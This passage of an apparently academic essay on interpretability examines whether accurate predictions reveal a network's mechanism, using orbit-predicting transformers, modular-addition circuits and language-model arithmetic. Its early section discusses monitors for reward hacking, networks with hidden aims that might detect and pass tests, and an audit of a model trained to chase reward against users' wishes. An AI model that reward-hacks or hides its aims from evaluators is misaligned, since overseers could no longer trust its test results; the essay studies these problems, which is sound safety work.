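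This reply is largely convincing, and Joshi and colleagues accept part of it. They note that sorting inputs into two classes requires less certainty about a network's internal variables than editing individual facts does. They demand evidence that rules out the rival explanations relevant to a particular use, and varied tests can sometimes provide it. The reply fails when researchers cannot produce the conditions that matter, or cannot tell whether the network behaves in a test as it would elsewhere.

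### Two claims about safety

Consider the claim "this monitor catches most cases of this kind". Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), from an interpretability company, describes probes that detect reward hacking, in which a network cheats to obtain a high score instead of doing the task properly. Suppose that reviewers collect 1,000 cases of reward hacking at random and such a monitor flags 930 of them. The standard calculation gives

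margin of error = 1.96 × √(0.93 × 0.07 / 1,000) ≈ 0.016,

so the monitor probably catches between 91% and 95% of cases like these. Whether the network "knows" it is cheating, as the title has it, makes no difference to this figure.

The claim needs some further support. A monitor that flagged everything would catch every case, so users also need to know how often it raises false alarms. The sample must include cases that are hard to notice, which is difficult when reviewers notice only the obvious ones. Users must also repeat the test if the network changes. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026), from the British government body that tests advanced AI, warns that the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques are still poorly understood. But more and better samples can address all these problems. The claim can rest on predictive fit because it concerns cases similar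 to those in the sample and allows for some failures.

"This network has no hidden aim" is a different kind of claim because it covers conditions that nobody has tried, and a single exception would make it false. If a network behaves well in 10,000 randomly chosen uses, its true rate of misbehaviour could still easily be 3 in 10,000. A network with a hidden aim might also behave well because it had no occasion to pursue that aim, or because it had detected the test.

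The value of a clean test therefore depends on how likely a network with a hidden aim would be to pass. Call this probability *p*. Suppose that someone initially puts the chance of a hidden aim at 10%, and that a network without one always passes. After a pass, the chance is

0.1 × *p* / (0.1 × *p* + 0.9).

If *p* is 0.05, the chance falls to about 0.6%. If *p* is 0.9, it falls only to 9%, and if *p* is 1, it stays at 10%. We can't read *p* from the test results, and estimating it requires some idea of how a hidden aim would work in the network, when it would affect behaviour, and whether the network could detect the test.

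Researchers can study *p* by planting an aim in a network and seeing whether other people can find it. In an exercise that Anthropic described in 2025, one team trained a language model to do whatever it expected the scoring system used in training to reward, even when users would not want it. Four other teams investigated the model without knowing this, and three found the aim. This shows that such audits can work, but as with MacDiarmid and colleagues' probes for planted behaviour, the result may not carry over to an aim that arose by accident.

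The alternative is to reason from the mechanism itself. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, Winer (2026) describes how the Alignment Research Center hopes to do this. Its researchers want to track the structure that a network acquires during training and use it to estimate the probability of catastrophic behaviour, even if no such behaviour has appeared in a test. They do not yet have a method that works for a powerful network. For now, a developer can make a weaker claim, based on fit, that an audit known to find a certain share of planted aims found none in this network.

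## Whether accurate prediction requires the law behind the data: transformers trained on planetary orbits

Physicists know the law behind planetary orbits, so researchers can check whether a network that predicts the orbits has learned it. Nobody knows in advance, by contrast, what a hidden aim would look like inside a language model. Keyon Vafa and colleagues ran the orbit check in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* and found no tendency toward Newtonian mechanics in the network. They compare the question of whether such a network has learned the law with the step from Kepler's ellipses to Newton's law of gravitation.

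### Ten million solar systems

Vafa and colleagues simulated ten million solar systems, each with a star and up to ten planets, and recorded the planets' positions at intervals of either a week or six months. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a token, so predicting a planet's next position was much like predicting the next word in a text. They then trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on the resulting 20 billion tokens.

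The network's predictions had an R² above 0.9999 on solar systems that were not in the training data. R² is the share of the variation that the predictions account for, so a perfect score is 1. Even 100 steps ahead, the network's average squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming the planet had not moved.

These predictions cannot show that the network uses Newton's law, however accurate they are. The simulation left out the planets' pull on one another, so every planet moves in an ellipse, and at least two methods reproduce its path. One fits an ellipse to the past positions and moves the planet along it at the speed Kepler's laws require. The other calculates the star's pull and uses it to update the planet's velocity and position in very small steps. The two methods give the same positions, as the eccentric and the epicycle do for the sun, but only the second calculates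 the star's pull.

### The inductive bias probe

Vafa and colleagues therefore studied how the network learns new tasks. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to favour some guesses over others about cases its examples don't cover. In Newtonian mechanics, the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies make up the system's state, which determines how the bodies will move. A network that organises orbits by state should treat orbits with similar states alike, even on a new task.

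The test has five steps.

1. Invent a quantity that depends only on the state, such as a weighted sum of the positions, velocities and masses, and calculate it for 100 examples.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the network on these examples, which means training it further until it predicts the invented quantity from the orbit.
3. Record the copy's predictions for other orbits.
4. Repeat this for 100 sets of examples, starting each time from the original network.
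5. Do the same with an "oracle", a simple predictor that receives the true state instead of the orbit.

For any two orbits, the researchers can then calculate

similarity = −average of (prediction for one orbit − prediction for the other)²,

where the average covers all 100 copies. Two orbits in nearly the same state should have a similarity close to zero, and the oracle shows what value to expect for every other pair. If the network generalised as the oracle does, a graph of one set of similarities against the other would follow the diagonal. It did not. The copies often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states, and different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state.

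This is evidence about how the network learns, which may differ from how it already computes orbits. Vafa and colleagues studied learning because people mostly use such networks by adapting them to new tasks. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, Vafa describes the method as a test bed of problems with known answers, which scientists could use to judge how far to trust a network when the answer is unknown.

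### Five laws of gravity

Vafa and colleagues next fine-tuned the network to predict force on the orbits of our solar system. They gave it the true force at 1% of the points, and it predicted the force at the other points poorly. They then fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems. To find what law the predictions followed, they ran symbolic regression, in which a program searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, on five samples of the predictions. In the formulas below, *m*₁ is the planet's mass, *m*₂ is the star's mass and *r* is the distance between them.

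| Source of the predictions | Force is proportional to |
|---|---|
| Newton's law | *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*² |
| Network, sample 1 | (sin(1 / sin(*r* − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/*r* + *m*₂) |
| Network, sample 2 | cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)) |
| Network, sample 3 | cos(sin(0.48 / *m*₁)) |
| Network, sample 4 | sin(*r* + 8569.2 + 1/*m*₁) |
| Network, sample 5 | cos(cos(e^*m*₂)) |

Three of the five formulas do not contain the distance. The same search found Newton's law all five times when it was run on predictions from an oracle, which averaged the known forces in the two most similar states.

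Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. This goes beyond their evidence. One fine-tuned network made all the predictions, and the samples were drawn at random from a single test set, so there is no reason to think the network treated them differently. More probably, no short formula fits its predictions, and the search for one settled on a different formula that fit poorly each time.

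The oracle also had the advantage of receiving the planet's mass. An orbit reveals very little about this mass, because a light planet and a somewhat heavier one follow almost the same path around a star. The researchers partly compensated by giving the network two force values from every test system. They also trained another network on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, where both bodies move noticeably and their motion does reveal the masses. The search still returned a force proportional to *m*₁ / e^*r* instead of Newton's law, so missing information about mass doesn't fully explain the failure.

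Three language models from 2025 did little better on a similar task. Vafa and colleagues gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro lists of 450 positions with the force at ten of them, without saying that the numbers were forces, and asked for the remaining values. Most of the answers were poor, even though the models' training texts discuss gravitation at length.

### Othello boards that allow the same moves

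Vafa and colleagues also applied their method to Othello. Their transformer's top choice was a legal move 99.9% of the time. They gave every board a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tuned copies of the network to predict the labels from lists of moves. One score measured whether the copies gave the same answer for different lists that lead to the same board, and the other measured whether they told different boards apart. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, the transformer scored 0.70 on the first and 0.62 on the second.

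The network was better at telling boards apart when they allowed different moves (a score of 0.63) than when they allowed the same ones (0.46). Other networks, fine-tuned to reconstruct the whole board, often got some squares wrong but still produced a board with the right legal moves. This is understandable, since their original training had only required them to predict the next move.

These results are compatible with the original Othello-GPT work, where altering the board representation changed the network's moves. That network used the representation for the task it was trained on. A network can do this and still fail to apply the representation to a new task after 100 examples.

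There is also reason to doubt what the scores measure. A transformer with no Othello training scored 0.71 and 0.84 on the same test, at least as well as the trained one. Yet the trained transformer was much better at learning facts about the board, such as which colour has more discs (96% accuracy against 75%). Across ten networks, higher combined scores went with lower accuracy on one such task, and the correlation calculated from the published results is −0.96. Vafa and colleagues report it without its sign, as 0.96, and say that networks with better scores learn such tasks better. One untrained network strongly influences the correlation, but the relationship is also negative among the five trained networks.

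### Whether fine-tuning destroys what it measures

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, repeated the orbit experiment and reached a different conclusion. They left the network unchanged and trained a linear probe to read the force from its tenth layer. Over 50 test sets, the probe's output had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force, compared with 0.45 for a linear probe given only the raw positions. The network's layers had therefore made the force easier to recover with a linear probe. After full fine-tuning, the network's own force predictions had a correlation of 0.05 with the true force. For Jupiter the correlation was about −0.9, meaning that the predicted force tended to point away from the sun.

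Internò and colleagues found that fine-tuning mostly altered the deeper layers and made the planet's speed and distance harder to read from them. They attribute this to narrow fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass. That may well explain the poor results for our own solar system, but it can't explain the five strange formulas, because the stars in that test had many different masses.

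Their evidence for Newton's law is also weak. They ran symbolic regression on the probe's readings, got seven candidate formulas, and highlighted one that adds a complicated sine term to 0.1 / *r*². Under another candidate, 1 / (1/*r* + 1.16), gravity gets stronger with distance. The probe does show that the network held a good deal of information about force before fine-tuning, which is a reason not to treat the failed force predictions as proof that the information was never there.

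### Two past positions or a hundred

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) accept that the original network did not learn Newtonian mechanics and attribute this to its design. Each coordinate bin starts out as a random vector, so the network has to learn from the data that bin 3,000 lies next to bin 3,001. In the network that Vafa's team released, a linear probe recovered the coordinates from these vectors with an R² of only about 0.86. Liu and colleagues call this a "deal breaker" for learning the law of gravity. That seems too strong, since the network predicted positions almost perfectly and its deeper layers contained readable information about force.

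They trained new networks on simulated orbits around a fixed sun, with three changes. They replaced the bins with continuous coordinates. They added random noise to the past positions during training, because without it small errors built up until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew away. They also varied the context length, which is the number of past positions the network can use. Predicting the next position with Newton's law takes only two, because together they give the planet's velocity and the more recent one determines the force. The table shows how well linear probes could read each kind of quantity.

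| Context length | R² for force | R² for the ellipse's size, shape and orientation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 positions | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 positions | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

Liu and colleagues call the short-context network Newtonian and the long-context network Keplerian. They found a gradual transition between the two at intermediate context lengths. The Keplerian network predicted more accurately, which Liu and colleagues think is because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise than a force calculated from two. Choosing the network with the better predictive fit would therefore have meant choosing the one from which force was harder to read.

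### Readable quantities that the network may not use

The labels "Newtonian" and "Keplerian" themselves rest on how well a probe fits the activations. A probe can succeed even if the network never calculates a force. Suppose a planet moves in a circle of radius 1, in units where the star's pull at that distance gives an acceleration of 1. At three moments 0.2 apart, its horizontal coordinate is 0.980067, then 1, then 0.980067 again. The acceleration at the middle moment is approximately

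(next − 2 × current + previous) / 0.2² = (0.980067 − 2 + 0.980067) / 0.04 ≈ −0.997,

and the true value is −1. The calculation is just a weighted sum of three positions, which is exactly what a linear probe can compute. If a network's activations contain the last two positions and an accurate prediction of the next, a probe can read the direction and approximate size of the force along each axis, even if the network made its prediction by continuing a curve. The approximation is worse where the planet moves quickly, so this may not account for the whole of the 0.999. But only an experiment that changes the activations could show whether the network uses the force.

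Two years earlier, Ziming Liu had helped set a stricter standard in *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?* (Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark, 2024). The researchers trained 25 small transformers to predict the motion of a weight on a spring. They considered three methods the networks might use, each with its own intermediate quantity, and found that linear probes could read all three quantities (the best R² values were 0.66, 0.67 and 0.84). They then replaced the networks' activations with values calculated from one intermediate quantity at a time. The replacements worked far better for one method, which multiplies the current position and velocity by a fixed table of four numbers. Artificial activations containing only this table produced similar probe scores for the other two methods, so their quantities were probably readable only as by-products. The results were much weaker when friction slowed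 the spring.

Liao and Cao (2026), in *The Objective Decides*, intervened on networks that predict physical motion, one of which predicts motion under an inverse-square force. Energy, which stays constant along an orbit, could be read from that network with an R² of 0.80. They replaced the energy reading with its value from another state and checked whether the prediction changed to match. The correlation was −0.02, where 1 would mean that the prediction matched the new energy and 0 that it was unaffected. For angular momentum, which is also constant, the R² was 0.99 and the correlation 0.02 in a similar system.

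These networks received the planet's position and velocity directly, so they could predict the next step without the energy. Liao and Cao also overwrote only one direction in the activations, and the network might have used a copy of the energy stored in another. Their result does not show that the short-context network ignores force, which is more directly relevant to the next position than energy is. Overwriting the force in that network could test this. If its next prediction moved by the amount Newton's law requires, there would be much better support for calling the network "Newtonian."

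Even if a network represents physical quantities well, its long-range predictions may be poor. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, show this with an artificial system that stores the exact state of a pole balanced on a cart. When they added errors to the rule that advances the state, probes could still read the state perfectly, but the system became worse at its task. In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) trained planetary transformers of about the original size to report angular momentum as well as positions. This improved the networks' forecasts, even though they did not use the reported value in making them. But Christou, Kar and colleagues warn that better readings of physical quantities do not automatically make long-range forecasts more reliable.

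### Kepler, Newton and Duhem's test

Liu and colleagues treat Newton's law as the mechanism behind the orbits and Kepler's ellipses as mere curve-fitting. Duhem would have called both representations, since neither explains what gravity is, but he would have preferred Newton's law for its wider scope and its role in predicting Neptune.

Finding out whether a network calculates force would not settle whether it has learned Newtonian mechanics. Physicists can derive the same orbits from the bodies' kinetic and potential energies without calculating forces. A network that worked this way would have learned the physics correctly, but a researcher who looked only for a force might miss it.

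Duhem's test is whether a rival account fits the same evidence. In the experiments by Vafa and colleagues, one rival is that the network may predict orbits by Newton's law but lose the law, or fail to reuse it, during fine-tuning. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, one rival is that the short-context network may simply continue a curve, with a force that can be read from it only as a by-product. Neither study rules out its rival. The orbit experiments show only that a network can predict planets' orbits almost perfectly without being able to apply Newton's law to a closely related task.

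Orbits for which the two methods disagree would provide better evidence. Planets that attract one another depart slightly from their ellipses, as Uranus did, so a network that fitted a fixed ellipse to each planet would make errors that researchers could calculate in advance. Vafa and colleagues left these attractions out, and Christou and colleagues built their multi-planet tests from independent orbits. Liu and colleagues speculate that a Newtonian network would perform better under conditions unlike its training. A fair test would need interacting planets in the training data, because a network trained only on planets that don't attract one another could not be expected to predict the effects of that attraction.

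## Whether the same answers can come from different algorithms: how networks add

The orbit experiments could not show whether a network calculated a force or continued a curve. Addition is easier to study because very small networks can learn it, and researchers have analyzed the internal workings of several of them. Some of these networks give the same answers but seem to reach them differently, although researchers disagree about how fundamental the difference is.

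### Weak and strong equivalence

In *Computation and Cognition* (1984), the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn distinguished two ways a computer program that simulates human thinking can match a person. The program is weakly equivalent to the person if it produces the same outputs from the same inputs, and strongly equivalent if it also uses the same algorithm. Selection sort and merge sort, for example, are weakly but not strongly equivalent to each other.

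A test can suggest weak equivalence where there is none, because it covers only some of the possible inputs. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II*, give an example from psychology. The language model GPT-3 did about as well as nine-year-old children on standard questions about what someone with a false belief will do. When another researcher changed the questions slightly, without changing the reasoning they required, GPT-3 did much worse.

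Strong equivalence depends on which operations count as single steps. Two programs might both find the area of a floor by multiplying length by width, one with a built-in instruction and the other by repeated addition. They follow the same algorithm if multiplication counts as one step, but not if each addition does. Pylyshyn proposed to settle such questions by first finding a system's functional architecture, the fixed set of basic operations from which it builds all its others.

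Pylyshyn used response times, as well as answers, as evidence about which algorithm people use. In an experiment by Saul Sternberg, people memorised a few digits and then judged whether a new digit was among them. They took about 40 milliseconds longer for each extra digit, which suggests that they checked the digits one by one. But people also take longer to answer questions about distant places on a map they are picturing, as if they were scanning an inner image. Pylyshyn objected that they might only be acting out how long it takes to scan a real map. When the task did not ask them to imagine moving across the map, distance no longer affected their response times. Response times therefore support a claim about an algorithm only if they reflect its basic operations and not what people believe about the task.

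Timing is less useful with an ordinary transformer, which puts each token through the same layers however hard the question is. But a transformer gives a score to every possible answer, and the pattern of these scores can serve a similar purpose.

### Adding on a circle

Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock. Three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock, because 13 − 12 = 1. With a modulus of 59, the numbers run from 0 to 58, and 40 + 30 gives 70 − 59 = 11.

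Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. They gave it 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It memorised those first, and its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. They concluded that it had learned a four-step method of adding that uses trigonometry.

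1. Place each number on a circle, at an angle of *w* times the number. Here *w* = 2π*k* / 113, and the whole number *k* is called the frequency. The network stores the sine and cosine of each angle.
2. Combine the two numbers with identities such as cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*).
3. Give each candidate answer *c* the score cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is right.
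4. Repeat this for several frequencies and add the scores.

The last step matters because a single frequency barely separates the right answer from the highest-scoring wrong ones. When *k* is 1, for example, the numbers on either side of the right answer score 0.998. Other frequencies give high scores to different wrong answers, so only the right answer scores highly on all of them. This network used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52).

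A sum of five cosines accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's scores. That is only predictive fit, but Nanda and colleagues also found the sine and cosine of *w*(*a* + *b*) in the activations of the MLP. When they removed the five frequencies, performance fell to the level of guessing, and when they removed all the others, it improved slightly, so the network clearly relies on these five. The experiments show less about how it combines *a* with *b*. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) says that Nanda and colleagues could not isolate the calculation in the second step.

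### Clock and Pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) named this algorithm Clock and described a different way of combining the numbers, which they named Pizza. They trained two small transformers to add modulo 59, and both learned to answer every pair correctly. One had ordinary attention and seemed to use Clock. The other, whose attention they fixed to treat all positions alike, seemed to use Pizza.

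Pizza starts from the same circle but takes the midpoint between the two numbers. Going round a clock face, 1 and 3 add up to 4, as do 12 and 4, and 6 and 10. The midpoints of the first two pairs lie towards 2, and the midpoint of the third lies towards 8, directly opposite. The midpoints for a given sum all fall on one line through the centre, and each sum has its own line, so a network can find the sum by working out which line the midpoint is on.

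The angle of this line is half the angle of the sum, so the network has to double it. It can do this approximately with absolute values, because |cos *t*| − |sin *t*| is close to cos 2*t*. Two ordinary units can together compute an absolute value if one passes on positive inputs and the other passes on negative inputs with the sign reversed. Clock instead has to multiply the two numbers' coordinates, and Zhong and colleagues think the network uses attention to do this.

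Pizza has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of the circle. On a clock face, 1 and 7 add up to 8, and 2 and 8 add up to 10, but both midpoints fall exactly at the centre and so give no direction. With a modulus of 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some come close, and their midpoints are very near the centre. For a frequency of 1, the scores are

Clock score = cos(2π(*a* + *b* − *c*) / 59)

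Pizza score = |cos(π(*a* − *b*) / 59)| × cos(2π(*a* + *b* − *c*) / 59).

The extra factor in the Pizza score is the midpoint's distance from the centre. The table shows how this distance affects the right answer's score and lead over the next best answer.

| Difference between *a* and *b* | Clock: score | Clock: lead | Pizza: score | Pizza: lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.0057 | 1 | 0.0057 |
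| 10 | 1 | 0.0057 | 0.86 | 0.0049 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.0057 | 0.48 | 0.0027 |
| 29 | 1 | 0.0057 | 0.03 | 0.00015 |

The right answer always scores highest under both formulas, so they are weakly equivalent. But under the Pizza formula, its lead nearly vanishes when the two numbers differ by 29, and a small error elsewhere in the network could then change the answer. Real Pizza networks reduce this risk by using several circles. The one that Zhong and colleagues describe used frequencies of 17, 3 and 44. At a difference of 29, the extra factors for these frequencies are 0.44, 0.08 and 0.39 respectively.

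The trained networks differed much as the formulas predict. Zhong and colleagues measured how much the right answer's score varied among pairs with the same difference, and divided this by its variation among all pairs. The ratio was 0.85 for the Clock network and 0.17 for the Pizza network, whose scores depended mainly on the difference. When they left each network only one circle, the Pizza network's accuracy fell to zero at certain differences, while the Clock network's did not depend on the difference. The Pizza network's scores also responded nearly equally to small changes in the representation of either number, as they should if the network adds the two representations before doing anything else.

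### How well the wrong formula fits

Suppose that a researcher who knew only about Clock fitted its formula to a network that used Pizza. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, tried this with artificial scores calculated from the Pizza formula, and Clock accounted for 81% of the variation. The reverse fit also gave 81%. For a single frequency, the figure follows from the extra factor, which has an average of 2/π and a mean square of 1/2:

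share explained = (2/π)² / (1/2) = 8/π² ≈ 0.81.

A researcher might well accept a fit of 81% as good evidence for Clock. In the Pizza network of Zhong and colleagues, Clock accounted for about 75% of the variation on each circle and Pizza for about 99%. The comparison shows that Pizza fits better, but it also illustrates Duhem's problem of missing rivals on a small scale, because nobody could have made the comparison before someone had thought of Pizza.

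Zhong and colleagues identify Pizza by the extra factor in the scores, not by a particular series of steps. They also prove that this factor appears in any symmetric weighted sum of the two numbers' coordinates. This factor is therefore good evidence that a network begins by adding the coordinates, but it doesn't show what the network does next. Only 34% of their one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in circles clear enough to study. The others also reached perfect accuracy, but Zhong and colleagues largely did not explain how.

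### One algorithm or two

The later paper *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* argues that Clock and Pizza networks both approximate the same method, which is based on the Chinese remainder theorem. Suppose a number from 0 to 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. Many numbers meet one of these conditions, but only 10 meets both. Similarly, each frequency in a network narrows the answer to a set of candidates, and the frequencies together pick out one. The match with the theorem is approximate because a prime modulus such as 59 has no smaller factors, so the candidates are numbers that lie close together on one of the circles.

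The theory predicts that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and experiments on both kinds of transformer matched this prediction. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes a similar scheme as a vote. Each unit's frequency and position on the circle determine which answers it favours, and the combined votes pick the right answer even though no single unit is reliable.

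These accounts allow for the difference between Clock and Pizza. The study of the Chinese remainder theorem compares its algorithm to a general method for searching a graph, which programmers can implement with different data structures. Clock and Pizza could likewise be two ways of carrying out the same general plan. Whether they are the same algorithm depends on how finely we describe them, as Pylyshyn's point about single steps implies. The general plan is enough to explain why a network needs only a few frequencies. To predict which pairs a network will get wrong when it has only one circle left, we also need to know whether it multiplies the coordinates or adds them.

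Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) go further in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, arguing that Clock, as Zhong and colleagues described it, does not occur naturally. They downloaded one network of each kind from the original study and examined groups of MLP units that shared a frequency. If the attention had already added the angles, as in Clock, the units' inputs should have traced a circle. In both networks the inputs filled a disc, as Pizza's midpoints do. They found a similar pattern across hundreds of networks they trained themselves.

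This is strong evidence that the "Clock" network also adds coordinates early on, but it doesn't show that the two kinds of network do exactly the same thing. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues report that some units in networks with ordinary attention also respond directly to the sum, as Clock would require. They repeated the test of how scores respond to small changes in each number, and describe the result as a "very strong difference" between the two kinds. But neither this test nor the one based on differences always separated them. A network with ordinary attention may therefore mostly add coordinates and use attention for a limited amount of multiplication.

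Networks with the same algorithm can still differ in implementation, Marr's third level. Sager and colleagues trained networks with a modulus of 31 and varied how strongly each unit learned from its errors. A measure of how many of the 256 units in one layer took part rose from about 154 to 254, but their tests found the same periodic calculation throughout. Networks that used more units coped better with random deletions, while those that used fewer learned subtraction about twice as fast. The trigonometric formula picked the right answer for every pair left out of training, but it accounted for only 57% of the variation in scores in the smaller circuits and 42% in the larger ones. Checking only its answers would not have shown how much of the networks' output it failed to describe.

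### Addition in language models

Language models learn ordinary, non-modular addition as a by-product of predicting text. Researchers have proposed three main accounts of how they add.

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues argue that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics". They studied four models, including Llama3-8B and GPT-J, on short addition, subtraction, multiplication and division problems. By swapping activations between problems, they found a circuit in Llama3-8B of a few attention heads and most of the MLPs. When they replaced everything else with average activations, the circuit kept 96% of the network's performance, measured by how close the right answer's score came to the highest score.

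That figure shows where the calculation happens but not how it works. The researchers then examined the 200 most important units in each of 16 layers. Many responded to a simple pattern, such as an even first number or a result between 150 and 180, and raised the scores of answers that fitted it. A computer program matched 91% of the units to at least one such pattern. No unit could solve a problem alone, but units responding to different patterns could together favour a single answer.

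Nikankin and colleagues then switched off all the units for one pattern at a time. Accuracy on problems that fitted the pattern fell by an average of 29 points from about 95%, and accuracy on other problems fell less. Switching off units that matched several patterns in the same problem lowered accuracy much more than switching off the same number of unrelated units. The units therefore help with the kinds of problem their patterns suggest. The patterns may not describe the units fully, though, because the researchers defined the categories themselves and accepted a match of about 60%.

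Kantamneni and Tegmark argue that language models add using a version of Clock. They tested GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, which the models got right 80.5%, 77.2% and 98% of the time. In all three, a number's activations were close to a combination of the number itself and its positions on four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 steps. A line combined with a circle makes a helix, so they call this a generalised helix.

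To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave the model a problem with a different first number and replaced that number's activations with values calculated from the helix for the original number. At the best layer, this raised the score of the original answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they used the real activations. The helix therefore reproduced about 86% of the effect with only nine quantities. A curve built from powers of the number, also using nine quantities, raised the score by 3.09.

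Kantamneni and Tegmark next found that the MLPs in layers 14 to 18 of GPT-J build a helix for the sum, and that later layers turn it into an answer. About 1% of GPT-J's units were enough to solve 80% of the problems. When they replaced the inputs to these units with values from a formula based on the helices, GPT-J kept roughly 75% of the performance it had with the real inputs.

Kantamneni and Tegmark did not find out how GPT-J combines the helices for the two numbers into one for the sum, the step where Clock and Pizza differ. Pizza also produces a point whose angle represents the sum, so finding such a point is not enough to identify Clock. Their evidence supports addition on circles more strongly than it supports calling the method Clock. They acknowledge that Clock might be only one of several methods at work, especially in Llama3.1-8B, where the helix for the sum had less effect.

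The third account, Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The researchers used a replacement model to diagram which internal features, or recognisable patterns of activity, influenced which others. One path estimated that the sum was near 92, while a parallel path used the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the answer ends in 5. Together they gave 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5. The features for adding 6 and 9 were also active in other settings, for example when the network was working out the year in which a scientific journal published its 36th volume.

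Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues tested their diagrams by suppressing groups of features and checking whether later features and the answer changed as expected. They gave no percentage for how much of Claude 3.5 Haiku's addition the two paths explain. They reported that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even then it captured only a fraction of the computation. The other studies' percentages are not directly comparable with each other, since 96% refers to a set of components and 75% to a formula for what selected units receive.

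### Whether the three accounts are rivals

The heuristics and the helix cannot simply describe different networks, because both research groups studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. But they may describe different aspects of the same calculation. Suppose that a unit receives this quantity from the ten-step circle, where *s* is the sum:

input = cos(2π(*s* − 5) / 10) − 0.9.

The cosine is 1 for sums ending in 5, 0.81 for sums ending in 4 or 6, and lower for all others. If the unit turns negative inputs into zero, it is active only when the sum ends in 5. It would be correct to describe the unit either as a heuristic for answers ending in 5, as Nikankin and colleagues would, or as reading the helix for the sum, as Kantamneni and Tegmark would.

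The two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku are consistent with this account. A path for the last digit needs only the information on the ten-step circle. A rough estimate could come from the line or from the hundred-step circle, where neighbouring numbers lie close together. The paths also resemble heuristics that respond to a range of results or to a final digit. These connections are only plausible, because none of these studies compared the three accounts in a single network. Language models also differ in how they split numbers into tokens. Gemma-2-9B, for example, receives each digit separately, so it must need a further method of combining them.

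Williams and colleagues suggest judging ways of dividing up a network by how well they support causal understanding, prediction and control. By that standard, the helix is more useful for changing a number inside GPT-J, and the heuristics for predicting which problems the model will do worse on when someone removes certain units.

However, Kantamneni and Tegmark hold that GPT-J first constructs the sum and then reads off the answer, while Nikankin and colleagues describe an unordered collection of rules without a single algorithm. An interchange intervention could help decide between these accounts. Suppose a researcher replaces the representation of 95 with that of 72 while GPT-J works on 36 + 59. If the answer depends on a single representation of the sum, it should change to 72. If many rules respond directly to 36 and 59, they should continue to favour 95. Kantamneni and Tegmark found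 that inserting a helix for the sum strongly affected GPT-J's answer, which supports their view for that network but does not rule out additional rules that bypass the helix.

### When a network describes its own method

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues also asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had arrived at 95. Its answer described adding the ones to get 15, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens. Children learn this method at school, and it does give 95, but the researchers had traced a different method, in which no step carried a 1.

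The network learned to write such replies from training data containing many explanations of addition by people who carry the 1. It learned to add through separate adjustments to its weights, which favored correct answers however the network reached them. Ordinary training on text does not compare an explanation with the activations that produced the answer. A network can therefore become good at both tasks without any link between them, so the reply need not be an attempt to deceive.

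People make similar mistakes. In a 1977 paper, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who were asked to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but explained their choice by its quality. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their behaviour by relying on a plausible theory rather than by observing what caused it.

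In Pylyshyn's terms, the method Claude 3.5 Haiku described is weakly equivalent to the one it seems to have used. More answers to easy sums would not distinguish the two methods, but mistakes might. Someone who forgets to carry the 1 in 36 + 59 gets 85. A network that combines a rough estimate with a last digit could also get 85 if its estimate were too low. But forgetting to carry always makes the answer too low and can happen only when there is something to carry. A poor estimate could also make the answer ten too high, or cause a mistake in a sum such as 41 + 52, where there is nothing to carry.

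A researcher could test the self-report more directly by looking for activations that record whether there is a 1 to carry. If the network uses such a record, replacing it with the one from 41 + 52, which has no carry, should change the network's answer for 36 + 59 from 95 to 85. If it does, the self-report will have led to a discovery. Without such a test, the self-report is only a hypothesis about the network, and the fact that the network wrote it adds little support.

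The case against the self-report depends on how accurate the tracing is, and it concerns a network that answered before explaining its method. A language model that writes out each step before answering may use what it has written, because the text becomes part of its input. Researchers can check this by altering a written step, such as the carried 1, and seeing whether the final answer changes.

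## Whether interventions single out one mechanism

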